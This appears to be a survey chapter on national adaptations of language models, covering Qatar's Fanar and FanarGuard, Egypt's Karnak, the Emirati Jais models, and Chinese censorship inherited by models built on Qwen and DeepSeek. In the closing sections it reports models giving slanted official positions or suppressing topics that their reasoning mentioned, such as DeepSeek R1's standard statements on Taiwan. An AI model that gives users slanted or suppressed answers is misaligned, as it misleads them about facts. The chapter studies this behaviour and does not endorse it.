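| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Command R+ | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Fatehkia and colleagues claim that FanarGuard agrees with people better than people agree with one another. The filter's average error was lower than people's, though only by 0.01, and so was its average squared error, which gives large misses more weight (1.12 against 1.29). But the comparison favours the filter, because the researchers compared it with the average of all three raters and each human with the average of just two, which is noisier. People did clearly better on the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect.

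The filter matches Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the models that scored its training data, with about one-eighteenth of the weights. The cultural examples were necessary for this, since the filter's agreement with the raters fell substantially when the team trained it on safety data alone.

An average error of 0.79 is large for a filter with a threshold at 3, because an answer that people rate 3.5 could easily be scored below 3. The human ratings are uncertain too. Of the 17 answers on which raters differed most, the researchers judged that four concerned debatable questions, four contained invented facts and five looked like rating mistakes. Three more concerned factual questions on subjects that may have made raters uncomfortable, such as laws on gay rights in Western countries.

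FanarGuard detects harmful content about equally well in English and Arabic. Its F1 score, which combines the share of blocked answers that were harmful with the share of harmful answers that were blocked, averaged 0.83 in English and 0.82 in Arabic on five public tests. Two filters built for English scored much lower in Arabic. WildGuard fell from 0.86 to 0.57, and MD-Judge fell from 0.85 to 0.29. A ministry that puts an English filter around its chatbot may therefore have little protection in its own language.

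FanarGuard scores one question and one answer at a time. It wasn't trained on long conversations, in which each answer may look acceptable while the advice as a whole drifts away from what is acceptable. Abbas and colleagues list safety over many exchanges as a priority for the next version of Fanar.

### Localizing a closed model

Wedgwood and colleagues prompted three closed models (GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini) and one open model, Qwen. Asking the models to predict a local's answer had a stronger effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemini than on Qwen. A government can therefore use instructions to localize a closed model that it rents, and add its own retrieval and filters before and after the provider's service.

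A government that uses a model hosted by its provider can't train away the model's refusals. Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4, because it often refused in certain languages. The provider can also replace the model, and instructions that worked on the old version may work differently on the new one. A government that has downloaded an open model can keep using the version it tested.

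### Wrappers compared with retraining

Changing the weights generally shifts values further than a prompt does, as Agarwal and colleagues found when they compared preference training with naming the user's country. In the FanarGuard test, human raters gave failing scores (below 3) to about 20% of answers from the Arabic models Fanar and ALLaM, and to 30% to 37% of those from GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma. The real difference may be larger, because the test included many questions that Fanar had already answered badly. Qatar also uses a filter because about one answer in five still failed with retrained weights.

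One result seems to favour prompting. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models made for particular languages, and none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting local answers. For Arabic, the prediction prompt moved Gemini and GPT-5.4 towards local opinion but moved Jais-2-8B, an Arabic model, slightly away from it. However, the local models were smaller. The score also measures movement from each model's own starting point, so a model whose answers already matched local opinion would have little room to improve.

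Adding a 300-token system prompt to a model with 27 billion weights takes about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ operations per conversation, at two operations per weight for each token. Fanar's continued pretraining took as much computation as adding that prompt to more than a billion conversations. The filter FanarGuard took 71 hours to train on one H200 chip, about a thousandth of the chip-hours for Fanar's continued pretraining, which used slightly older chips. FanarGuard has 4 billion weights to Fanar's 27 billion, so using it to check every answer adds roughly 15% to the computation.

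**Speed of revision.** A ministry can edit a system prompt or blocklist in minutes and retrain a filter in days. Continued pretraining takes weeks, and the ministry must then repeat the post-training and tests. This speed also makes filters and prompts easier to abuse, because an official can have a subject blocked the same afternoon. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies facing punishment for allowing too much tend to block too much. An operator using FanarGuard could block too much by raising a single number.

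**Auditability.** If the operator publishes a system prompt, a blocklist or a list of approved documents, anyone can read it, which makes it easier to audit than a policy contained in billions of weights. Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it. An instruction not to mention whose values the model represents makes a wrapper even harder to detect. FanarGuard is more open than most filters in that its team offers public access to it and has released its cultural test set. An auditor could submit a critical and a flattering answer to the same question and compare the scores.

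A system prompt applies in every language, but the model may follow it better in some than in others. Filters also work better in some languages than in others, as the results for WildGuard and MD-Judge show. Retraining has the same weakness, since values learned from text in one language may carry over only partly to another. Whichever method a ministry uses, it has to test the system in each language it offers.

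A wrapper stays on the operator's servers, so downloaded copies of the model don't include it. As Liu and colleagues put it, restrictions in the service apply only to the provider's own users, while restrictions in the weights go with every copy. DeepSeek's hosted chatbot can therefore behave differently from its downloaded weights. Someone who downloads Fanar's earlier 9-billion-weight model gets the values that Qatar trained into it but none of the routing or filters. If a government wants its values to reach schools and companies that run their own copies, it has to put those values in the weights.

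## Qatar's Fanar and other Arabic adaptations

Fanar, named after the Arabic word for lighthouse, is one of the best documented national models. The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, builds and runs it, and Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology sponsored the first version. The team has tried both training a model from scratch and retraining a foreign one, but for now it only does the second.

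### From two models to one

The first version of Fanar, from January 2025, ran two language models, Fanar Star and Fanar Prime (Abbas, Ahmad et al., 2025, *Fanar: An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform*). The team trained Star, which had 7 billion weights, from scratch. Prime had 9 billion and started from the pretrained checkpoint of Google's Gemma 2. Both were trained on the same collection of nearly a trillion tokens, about 40% Arabic, 50% English and 10% code. Star went through the full collection twice and then a filtered version, while Prime went through the full collection once.

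A classifier routed questions about mathematics, science and reasoning to Prime, which was built on Google's model, and religious questions to a retrieval system that drew on Islamic websites. Everything else went to Star, which Qatar had trained itself, so Star normally answered requests for personal advice, such as how to handle a quarrel with a neighbour.

In March 2026 the team replaced both models with Fanar-27B, a retrained version of Gemma 3 27B, so prompts about the quarrel now also go to a model that Google pretrained. Cost was one reason the team stopped training models from scratch. By the $6ND$ rule, training Star took at least $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, over four times as many as the continued pretraining of Fanar-27B, even though Fanar-27B has nearly four times as many weights.

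The other reason was that Prime was the stronger of the two early models. Abbas and colleagues concluded that starting from an existing model gives a significant head start, and that the quality of the extra text matters more than its quantity because the base has already been trained on trillions of tokens. The comparison between Star and Prime wasn't quite even, since Prime had more weights and Gemma 2 had already been trained on 8 trillion tokens. But a government adapts an existing model precisely to get the benefit of that earlier training.

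The Fanar team plans to return to training from scratch with Fanar 3.0, partly to escape the design constraints of someone else's checkpoint. It also says that it is beginning to see a "ceiling" on what continued pretraining can achieve with so few tokens, and that the next version will need a much larger Arabic dataset.

### Three recipes and a merged model

The Fanar-27B team ran continued pretraining with three mixtures of text, which it calls recipes. It followed each with annealing, a short run of 8 billion tokens in which the learning rate falls steadily to zero so that the weights can settle. The Arabic average below comes from the first version of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a public suite of tests.

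| Model | Text | Tokens | Arabic average | After annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, pretrained | | | 63.32% | |
| Recipe 1 | Curated Arabic and English, with code | 50 billion | 63.32% | 65.13% |
| Recipe 2 | Some of the same, plus educational web pages | 70 billion | 61.14% | 64.95% |
| Recipe 3 | Curated text, plus English web pages and their Arabic translations | 30 billion | 57.33% | 65.59% |
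| Merged model | | | 66.62% | |

None of the recipes raised the Arabic average by itself, and two lowered it. Abbas and colleagues point out that annealing after the third recipe added 8.26 points, but most of that made up for what the recipe had lost. The resulting Arabic average was 2.27 points higher than Gemma's. The English average stayed close to 80% throughout and ended at 80.10%, compared with 79.99% for Gemma.

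The learning rate was very low, peaking at $10^{-6}$ and falling to half that during each recipe. The team chose it to avoid catastrophic forgetting, after trying many settings on a smaller Gemma with 4 billion weights. Such small updates preserve Gemma's mathematics and English, and probably much of its outlook.

The final pretrained model is a weighted average of three checkpoints:

$$\theta_{\text{Fanar}} = 0.6\,\theta_{1} + 0.2\,\theta_{2} + 0.2\,\theta_{3}$$

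Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the annealed checkpoints from the first two recipes, and $\theta_3$ is the checkpoint from the third recipe before annealing. Because the shares add up to 1, the same model is Gemma plus a weighted sum of changes:

$$\theta_{\text{Fanar}} = \theta_{\text{Gemma}} + 0.6\,\Delta_1 + 0.2\,\Delta_2 + 0.2\,\Delta_3$$

where $\Delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{Gemma}}$. A change that all three checkpoints share survives in full, but one found only in the second shrinks to a fifth of its size. The first recipe's curated text therefore had the most influence. That may matter for values, because the curated collection includes Arabic news and literature, while the third recipe leans heavily on English web pages in translation. A translated page teaches Arabic vocabulary, but whatever opinions it contains are still those of the English original.

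Oddly, the best mixture includes the checkpoint with the lowest Arabic score. The team says only that it made this choice empirically. If it compared mixtures on the same tests it reported, the 66.62% is slightly inflated, because the best result of many attempts is usually partly due to luck.

Abbas and colleagues also report two totals for the training text. Their results table gives about 166 billion tokens, the sum for the three merged checkpoints (58, 78 and 30 billion). Their abstract gives about 120 billion across three recipes, although the recipes alone add up to 150 billion. The 120 billion figure may leave out the third recipe, or it may count text shared between recipes only once.

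The Arabic gain looks less certain in the finished chatbots. After its own chat training, Fanar-27B scored 74.67% on ArabicMMLU, a set of school exam questions, against 72.21% for Google's chat version of Gemma. But Google's version was slightly ahead on an Arabic translation of a general knowledge test (67.65% to 67.40%) and further ahead on the newer edition of the leaderboard suite (70.95% to 69.40%). Any clear advantage Fanar has over Gemma must therefore be in something other than general knowledge in Arabic.

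### How Fanar learned its values

The team did most of its deliberate work on values in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning used 3,985,215 examples. A further stage with 54,321 long examples taught the model to handle long inputs but made some of its short answers worse, so the team fine-tuned it again to repair them. It then applied direct preference optimization (DPO) with about 280,000 preference pairs.

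Many of the examples came from public American datasets in English. The Qatari team used a language model to grade them against criteria the team had written, including value alignment and cultural appropriateness. The team then translated the examples that passed into Arabic and adjusted their cultural references. The fine-tuning set shrank by nearly half when the team replaced its old grader, a small Llama 2, with Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba and set a stricter threshold.

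For cultural training, the team sorted answers that users had flagged in the live service into categories, and turned these into templates for new prompts. The material covers social norms, family and community, public conduct, religious traditions, and "political and regional sensitivities". Abbas and colleagues don't list the subjects under that last heading or the answers they wanted, so an outsider can't tell whether it covers, say, criticism of Qatar's government.

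Other models then wrote both answers in each pair. In one logged exchange, a user asks whether sex before marriage is permissible, and the model replies that it is a personal choice if both people consent. An answer like this would be the rejected one, paired with an answer that takes account of the Islamic prohibition.

To get rejected answers, the team used models without safety training, such as the Dolphin models, which other developers had made from Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Instruct versions of Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral wrote ordinary prompts and answers. Two Qwen models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command R+ then scored the results as a committee. The team kept a pair only if the preferred answer scored at least one point higher. It also paired answers that users had disliked with improved versions.

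One strength of this design is that the two answers differ clearly in values, as *Value Drifts* found they need to. But an answer from an uncensored model may also be cruder or more careless than one from a polished chatbot, and DPO trains the model on every difference between them. Some of the training may have taught Fanar to be polite and tidy, which Gemma's chat version already was. Generating both answers with the same model, under opposite instructions, would better isolate the difference in values. Fanar's team used that method when building FanarGuard, its output filter.

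In the FanarGuard test, the two Qwen judges agreed only moderately well with Arabic-speaking raters, and an older Gemma model did much worse. Many of the subjects came from Qatari users' complaints, and humans annotated some of the data, but foreign models wrote and graded much of the rest. A language filter removed the answers that slipped into Chinese, but it can't detect foreign opinions written in fluent Arabic.

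The team finished by merging checkpoints again. The final chatbot is 40% the main DPO checkpoint, 20% a second DPO checkpoint and 40% a checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. If preference training changed a weight in both DPO checkpoints, only about 60% of that change remains. Merging may have made the model better across a range of tasks but somewhat weakened the effects of its cultural training.

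Fanar's team uses both training and a database lookup to quote scripture accurately. It had kept Quranic verses out of the training data, but found in logs that the model quoted them anyway. So the team taught Fanar to put markers around any verse, and a separate program looks the verse up and replaces it with the canonical text. A misquoted verse could offend a believer more than a badly judged opinion, and a database can correct the verse far more reliably than the opinion.

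### What an in-house score can prove

Abbas and colleagues tested the result on their own set of Arabic cultural questions, with a language model grading the answers. They also used two public tests, ACVA and PalmX. ACVA consists of the yes-or-no questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for the AceGPT project, and PalmX consists of multiple-choice questions about Islam and Arab culture.

| Model | In-house cultural score | ACVA | PalmX, Islam | PalmX, culture |
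|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-27B | 4.32 | 82.70% | 85.38% | 72.70% |
| ALLaM 7B | 4.10 | 76.79% | 84.56% | 67.50% |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat | 3.34 | 80.23% | 83.35% | 70.65% |
| Jais 2 70B | 3.30 | 76.34% | 89.03% | 75.70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.27 | 79.49% | 86.80% | 74.70% |
| Karnak | 3.26 | 81.01% | 85.99% | 75.10% |

Fanar scores far higher than Gemma on the test built by Fanar's developers but leads it by only 2.0 to 2.5 points on the public tests. Meta's Llama, which was not adapted for Arab users, scores higher than Fanar on both halves of PalmX.

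The two kinds of test can give different results without either being wrong. PalmX measures knowledge, and a model can state every rule of Islamic inheritance correctly and still advise a family to ignore them. The in-house test is supposed to measure how a model answers, which is closer to what Qatar wanted to change. Successful value training would therefore produce a large gain on the in-house test and a small one on PalmX.

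Training to the test could also explain this result. The team ran its cultural test after every training stage and used the weaknesses it found to choose the next round of data. Its staff defined cultural alignment for both the training and the test. Their definition is fairly strict. They labeled one logged answer, a recipe for a Caribbean cake soaked in rum, as culturally misaligned, though a Lebanese Christian might see nothing wrong with it.

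ALLaM's score is some evidence that the test measures more than likeness to Fanar. ALLaM is a small Saudi model from a different team, yet it finished second, well ahead of models up to ten times its size. (Abbas and colleagues describe this version as trained from scratch, although Chavez lists ALLaM among the models built on Llama.) In the FanarGuard study, human raters also failed fewer answers from Fanar and ALLaM than from foreign models, but Fanar's team ran that study too. The result for Jais 2 is harder to explain, because it is an Arabic model with excellent knowledge of Islam and it scored slightly below Gemma. Perhaps its makers put less work into values, or perhaps the judge gives higher scores to a deferential manner that Fanar and ALLaM share.

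The score therefore shows that Fanar's training did roughly what its builders intended, but not that Qataris, let alone Arabs in general, would choose its answers. To test that, the team would have to publish the questions and have people with no stake in Fanar compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### Foreign parts in a sovereign system

Abbas and colleagues say that QCRI designed, built and operates every component of Fanar, with "no dependency on external AI providers". They are also open about where the components came from:

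| Part of Fanar | Built on | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemma 3 27B | Google |
| Safety and culture filter | Gemma 3 4B | Google |
| Image and video understanding | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Alibaba |
| Translation | Llama 3 8B | Meta |
| Image generation | FLUX.1-schnell | Black Forest Labs |
| Search over Islamic texts | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Alibaba |

The translation system matters more than its place in the table suggests, because the team used its in-house translator to make Arabic training text for Fanar-27B. Fanar may therefore draw on Meta's model as well as Google's.

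The claim is reasonable if it is about who operates the models, since all these weights are stored on Qatari machines, beyond Google's control. Abbas and colleagues argue that open weights make sovereignty possible for a team that can't match the largest companies' budgets.

The claim is wrong as a description of how Fanar came about. Fanar drew on foreign weights, and closed American models also helped make its training data. Abbas and colleagues describe limited roles for these models, saying that Gemini wrote training questions about images and graded speech transcripts, and that GPT-4o served only as a benchmark. But elsewhere they list GPT-4o among the models that scored and filtered the language model's post-training data. GPT-4o also filled in missing labels for Arabic poems, and Gemini translated the examples that taught Fanar to use tools.

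They add that these models have no influence on how the platform behaves in use, but a model that helped choose the training examples must have some. If GPT-4o gives an answer a low score and the team discards it, Fanar never learns from that answer. The influence is probably small, because GPT-4o was one of several judges, and nobody at OpenAI can use it to control Fanar now. But it is still a foreign influence on Fanar's behaviour, and a government that wants to know whose values its model reflects would want to count it.

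### Egypt's Karnak and the Emirati Jais models

Other Arab developers have started from different bases.

| Model | Country | Built on | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-27B | Qatar | Gemma 3, Google | Pretrained |
| Karnak | Egypt | Qwen3, Alibaba | Instruct |
| Jais-adapted | United Arab Emirates | Llama 2, Meta | Pretrained |
| Jais 3 | United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon, Abu Dhabi | Instruct |

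Egypt's Applied Innovation Center built Karnak by fine-tuning the instruct checkpoint of Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the Qatari team's own tests, Karnak beat Fanar on ArabicMMLU by 81.23% to 74.67%, and by wider margins on two other Arabic knowledge suites. But it scored 3.26 on the team's cultural test, below even the unadapted Gemma. If that test is fair, Karnak has broad knowledge but still answers like a foreign chatbot. This would fit its starting point, since Alibaba had already trained the checkpoint to answer questions in a particular way, although Karnak's builders may have had different priorities from Qatar's.

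The Jais family has switched between the two approaches. The original Jais, from 2023, was trained from scratch on Arabic, English and code. For Jais-adapted, the developers added Arabic words to the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 and continued its pretraining in Arabic and English. With *Jais 2* (2025) they went back to training from scratch, with up to 70 billion weights. Jais 2 beat Fanar on both parts of PalmX, so an Arabic model trained from scratch can compete if its developers can afford to build one that large.

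Jais 3 is again an adaptation, but its base is Emirati. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reported on it on 15 October. The base comes from K2 Horizon, a family of six models that the Institute of Foundation Models at Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released in September. MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, told The National (2026) that other developers can inspect the models' code, training data and methods as well as their weights. The institute then made Jais 3 with the companies Inception42 and Cerebras. Because it had also built the base, it could do two things that Qatar could not.

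*Jais 3* (2026) describes continued pretraining of K2 Horizon on 201.5 billion tokens, a quarter of them reused from that model's earlier training. Developers adapting Gemma can't do the same because Google keeps Gemma's training data private.

The UAE could also start safely from the instruct checkpoint, since the refusals and manners it kept were its own institute's, while Egypt took on those of a foreign company. The Jais developers wanted to preserve K2 Horizon's ability to plan tasks and use tools, which its makers had added after pretraining. The choice still carries a risk, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

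An Emirati base model can still carry foreign influence. MBZUAI says the institute has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi. Nearly half of K2 Horizon's roughly 22 trillion pretraining tokens are synthetic, meaning models wrote them. Before replaying K2 Horizon's chat data, the Jais team removed 789,812 of its 13.7 million conversations because an assistant's turn mentioned another model by name. In 27,120 of those removed, the assistant identified itself as that other model, usually ChatGPT. Some of the data must have come from ChatGPT, or from other models that had learned to call themselves by its name.

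Jais 3 also relies partly on Chinese models. Ordinary Arabic web pages and literature make up only 19% of its continued pretraining data, because the developers ran out of good Arabic text long before they reached their target. They used GLM-5, a Chinese model, and Jais 2 to translate English conversations into Arabic dialects, and Qwen, another Chinese model, to rewrite Arabic web pages in other styles. The UAE controls the weights at every stage of the lineage, but much of the Arabic text used to train them was generated by AI, including Chinese models.

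The average Arabic score of the 7-billion-weight version rose from 56.4 for K2 Horizon to 79.6 for Jais 3, according to Gulf News. This gain isn't comparable with Fanar's rise of 3.3 points, because Gemma 3 27B was already good at Arabic, the Fanar figure covers only pretraining, and each team used different tests. The Jais developers also chose and cleaned their own 24 benchmarks.

These figures provide little information about values. Jais 3's fine-tuning data includes questions about Islam, inheritance law and the UAE, but its reinforcement learning rewards only tasks that a program can check, such as grammar and mathematics. Its training includes no equivalent of Fanar's pairs of culturally right and wrong answers. Jais 3's developers seem to have treated culture mainly as knowledge the model should have, while Fanar's developers also treated it as part of how the model should answer.

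### Tests by outsiders

An outside test of Fanar comes from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models and so competes with QCRI. AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, present QIMMA, a leaderboard built almost entirely from questions written in Arabic. They tested Fanar's earlier 9-billion-weight version, which is built on Gemma 2, alongside Google's much larger Gemma 3 chat model:

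| Test | Fanar 9B | Gemma 3 27B, chat |
|---|---|---|
| AraDiCE-Culture | 74.44 | 62.78 |
| ArabCulture | 70.71 | 42.11 |
| PalmX | 73.18 | 71.62 |
| Average for culture | 72.78 | 58.84 |

About two-thirds of Fanar's 14-point lead over a model three times its size comes from ArabCulture, a test with suspicious scores, so the lead is weaker independent support for Fanar than 14 points would suggest. The Saudi model ALLaM scored 35.84 on ArabCulture, below Gemma, but 78.89 on AraDiCE-Culture and 76.84 on PalmX. Its low ArabCulture score is probably due to the test's format rather than a lack of knowledge about Arab culture.

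The leaderboard scores these tests by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, rather than by evaluating the text it writes. The Jais 3 developers consider this method unsuitable for modern models that reason before answering. On the leaderboard's poetry test, where most models score about 50 or more, Fanar got 0.02, almost certainly because its answers didn't follow the required format. On PalmX, where format seems to have affected these models less, Fanar leads Gemma by 1.6 points, close to what Fanar's own developers found for the newer version.

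The questions have faults too. AlQadi and colleagues had Qwen and DeepSeek models check each question, then sent doubtful ones to native Arabic speakers. They found PalmX questions with missing answers, though they discarded fewer than 1% of that test. Some ArabCulture questions treated a stereotype about a whole nation or sex as the correct answer, so a model had to repeat the stereotype to be marked correct.

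AraTrust is the QIMMA test that comes closest to measuring values, with 522 questions about truthfulness, ethics, privacy and safety. Fanar and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B both scored 88.51, while Gemma scored 85.44, so a model can do well on AraTrust without having Gulf values.

No outside group appears to have published a test of Fanar-27B on the questions that Qatar built it to answer differently, such as whether a daughter may marry against her family's wishes or what to tell a Muslim who has lost his faith. Testing only the downloaded model weights would not cover the system that many believers consult, because the live service sends many of these questions to Fanar-Sadiq, which looks up Islamic sources and gives a ruling, the evidence for it and an explanation. Fanar-Sadiq has handled millions of questions, and two large Islamic websites, IslamWeb and IslamOnline, already use it.

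## Chinese censorship in models built on Qwen and DeepSeek

Egypt's Karnak started from a checkpoint that Alibaba had already trained to chat, and Chinese law regulates what chatbots may tell the public about politics. A model built on such a checkpoint can inherit censorship, meaning refusals or official positions that the original developer built into it. Researchers have tested only a few derived models, and found anything from almost no censorship to refusals on about a third of politically sensitive questions.

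### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Providers must uphold "socialist core values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines national unity. In February 2024 a national standards committee turned these duties into numbers in a document called the Basic Requirements, which 35 institutions helped draft, including Alibaba and Huawei. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, describe the three tests that a chatbot has to pass:

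| Test | Smallest question bank | Questions put to the model | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 | More than 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test prevents a company from passing by training its model to refuse all political questions. When the model has to answer, the safest reply is often the government's position, which is acceptable content and doesn't count as a refusal. The rules therefore encourage slanted answers as well as refusals.

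The standard also covers training text. A company must reject a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, and it can't use material that China blocks, such as Wikipedia. So a pretrained checkpoint could lack some facts even before anyone trains it to refuse. Alibaba and DeepSeek don't publish their training text, so it's hard to tell how strictly they follow these rules.

Both documents apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a chatbot that Egypt runs in Cairo. A Chinese company could comply by filtering its Chinese website without changing the model's weights. Companies combine several methods. In 2023 Baidu, which makes the Ernie chatbot, said it cleaned the training data, controlled the words in prompts and managed the output. Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. In October 2023 shares in iFlytek fell by nearly 10%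 after its Spark model produced text calling Mao Zedong "narrow-minded" and "intolerant".

### Four Japanese derivatives

By July 2025, six Japanese companies had released at least 19 open models built on Qwen or DeepSeek. Some of these count as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and its research agency NEDO.

Ito and Takaguchi tested four Japanese models built on Qwen, 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama. They used 300 questions on subversion, national security and separatism from a compliance test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published in August 2024. They asked the questions in Chinese, cut every answer off at 100 tokens and searched it for set phrases. They counted "sorry" or "cannot answer" as a refusal, and "as an AI language model" as a reservation.

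| Models | Answers with a refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| The nine Qwen models among them, average | 54.2% |
| Japanese derivative A | 0% |
| Japanese derivative B | 0% |
| Japanese derivative C | 11.0% |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7% |
| Four Llama models, average | 5.8% |
| Llama 2 13B alone | 21.3% |

The four derivatives average 11.7%, about twice the Llama figure, and Ito and Takaguchi conclude that some derivatives are still influenced by Chinese censorship. But an average of four such different numbers is weak evidence about Japanese derivatives in general. The Chinese average is also a poor baseline, because it includes models from other companies that hardly refused. Individual Qwen models ranged from 30% to 67%, so derivative D may have lost half of its base model's refusals or none of them.

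A more serious problem is that many of the questions ask for help with something dishonest. One asks how to use emotional manipulation to distort history and attack the Communist Party's image. Another asks how false information could win support for Uyghur independence. A model trained not to help with disinformation can refuse these regardless of the target. Llama 2 13B, which was not subject to Chinese policy, refused about a fifth of the set. One of its replies was that it couldn't distort historical facts "as a responsible human being".

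*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) reports the same problem with another public set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them.

The Llama average is low partly because two of the four models, the original Llama 7B and 13B, are pretrained checkpoints that Meta never trained to refuse requests. Ito and Takaguchi note that these two models often gave irrelevant answers. A current American chatbot would probably have refused more of the questions, which would narrow the gap with the derivatives.

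The list of phrases can also lead to an undercount. It contains only Chinese phrases, so an apology in Japanese or English would count as an ordinary answer. It also misses official positions that a model states fluently. Derivative C answered a question about Taiwan by calling the island an inseparable part of China, and derivative D called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Neither answer, as translated, contains a phrase on the list. These two answers are the study's best evidence of inherited censorship, because a general rule against disinformation wouldn't produce them, but they probably aren't included in the 11.7%.

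### Why two derivatives were clean

Ito and Takaguchi read individual answers from derivatives A and B and found that they had lost much of their political character, so the zeros aren't just a failure of the phrase list. They don't name the models. All four models had continued pretraining on Japanese text, so that alone can't explain the difference.

The starting checkpoint is the most likely explanation, since most of Alibaba's refusals appear in the instruct checkpoint. Japanese companies have started from both pretrained and instruct checkpoints. In Ito and Takaguchi's list of derivatives, rinna's first model starts from Qwen-7B, a pretrained checkpoint, and ABEJA's starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

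Derivative D's wording fits this explanation. It used "as an AI language model" or a similar phrase in 17.7% of its answers, compared with 27% to 47% for the first two generations of Qwen and none for derivatives A, B and C. Models learn that phrase in chat training, so D probably started from a Qwen chat checkpoint or was trained on answers from one. D could have picked up the phrase from ChatGPT's answers, but not the official position on the Uyghurs.

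A and B may have scored zero only because they had no chat training when Ito and Takaguchi tested them. The original Llama scored zero for that reason, since it simply continues the text. In that case, A and B could start refusing later if the company trained them to chat on answers from a Chinese model.

### Refusals and slanted answers

Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice when it gives a slanted answer that repeats an official position or leaves out awkward facts. Chinese models differ in which of the two they produce. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders tested three Chinese chatbots in *Controlling information in the age of AI*. DeepSeek refused most often but did so in clear terms. Qwen gave longer answers and described reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation".

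DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, gives mostly slanted answers on subjects censored in China when researchers run it themselves. Naseh and colleagues collected questions from Reddit and Twitter on subjects that Chinese censors had removed from the internet, and had GPT-4o write more. They discarded every question that GPT-4o, o3-mini-high or Llama 3 8B treated as harmful, which solves the main problem with the compliance questions. Of the rest, they kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

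In 97.3% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a standard statement praising or defending China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. The other 2.7% were refusals, so a phrase list like the Japanese study's would have missed nearly all of the censored answers.

R1's censorship also varied with the language of the question. It censored 99.6% of the translated questions in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The researchers had selected questions that R1 censored in English, so some drop from the English figure was inevitable, but the Chinese result suggests that this effect is small. A national model built on R1 might therefore censor less in the national language than in Chinese.

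English answers aren't always less censored, however. China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes asking Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens the country's national security. The Chinese and Danish answers discussed how Beijing manages public opinion, while the English answer followed the leadership's priorities more closely. This was a single question, so it shows only that there are exceptions.

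Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tried to measure both kinds of censorship in R1 by comparing its reasoning with its answers. They asked DeepSeek's hosted version, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles. It returned an error or nothing for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of its keywords. Neither happened with 20 control topics unrelated to China.

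The 11.1% probably underestimates slant, because an answer that calls Taiwan part of China still contains the word "Taiwan". Qiu and colleagues therefore compared vocabulary too. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's actual answers used "transparency", "objective" and "data" less often, and "innovation" and "enhance" more often, which the researchers connect with propaganda.

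This evidence is weaker. V3 received a page of reasoning as its prompt and may well have responded by reviewing it. That would explain why "suggestion", "improve" and "comment" are also among the words missing from R1's answers. "Innovation" is common in state newspapers, but also in most writing about the economy.

Naseh and colleagues' higher censorship figures came from the full R1 model, on questions they had chosen because the model censored them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the figures were higher because Naseh and colleagues had tested smaller, distilled versions of R1 with stricter moderation, but those versions censored almost nothing.

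### What comes with the downloaded weights

A ministry gets the weights but not the filters on the Chinese company's website, so tests of the website can exaggerate what a derivative will inherit. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, an early comparison, found that Qwen gave different answers on Hugging Face and on its Chinese platform, while DeepSeek followed the Party line on both. Naseh and colleagues later put their 10,030 questions to other models that people can download:

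| Model | Official statements or refusals |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100%, by selection |
| DeepSeek-V3, used in making R1 | 13.4% |
| Four Qwen models retrained on R1's answers | 0.26% to 0.30% |
| Two Llama models retrained on R1's answers | 0.15% to 0.25% |
| QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model | 0.13% (13 clear refusals) |

DeepSeek made the six models in the third and fourth rows by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. It used about 800,000 of them. Most of the little censorship that carried over concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. (Yadav and colleagues found that one of these Llama models refused more neutral political questions than Meta's original, so the retraining may have made it more cautious in general without passing on R1's statements about China.)

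The low figure for QwQ is encouraging, but it comes from questions that R1 censors, and Alibaba's models may censor other subjects. It also counts only clear refusals, so it wouldn't include a fluent answer that repeated Beijing's position. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website, presumably because of filters that outsiders can't inspect.

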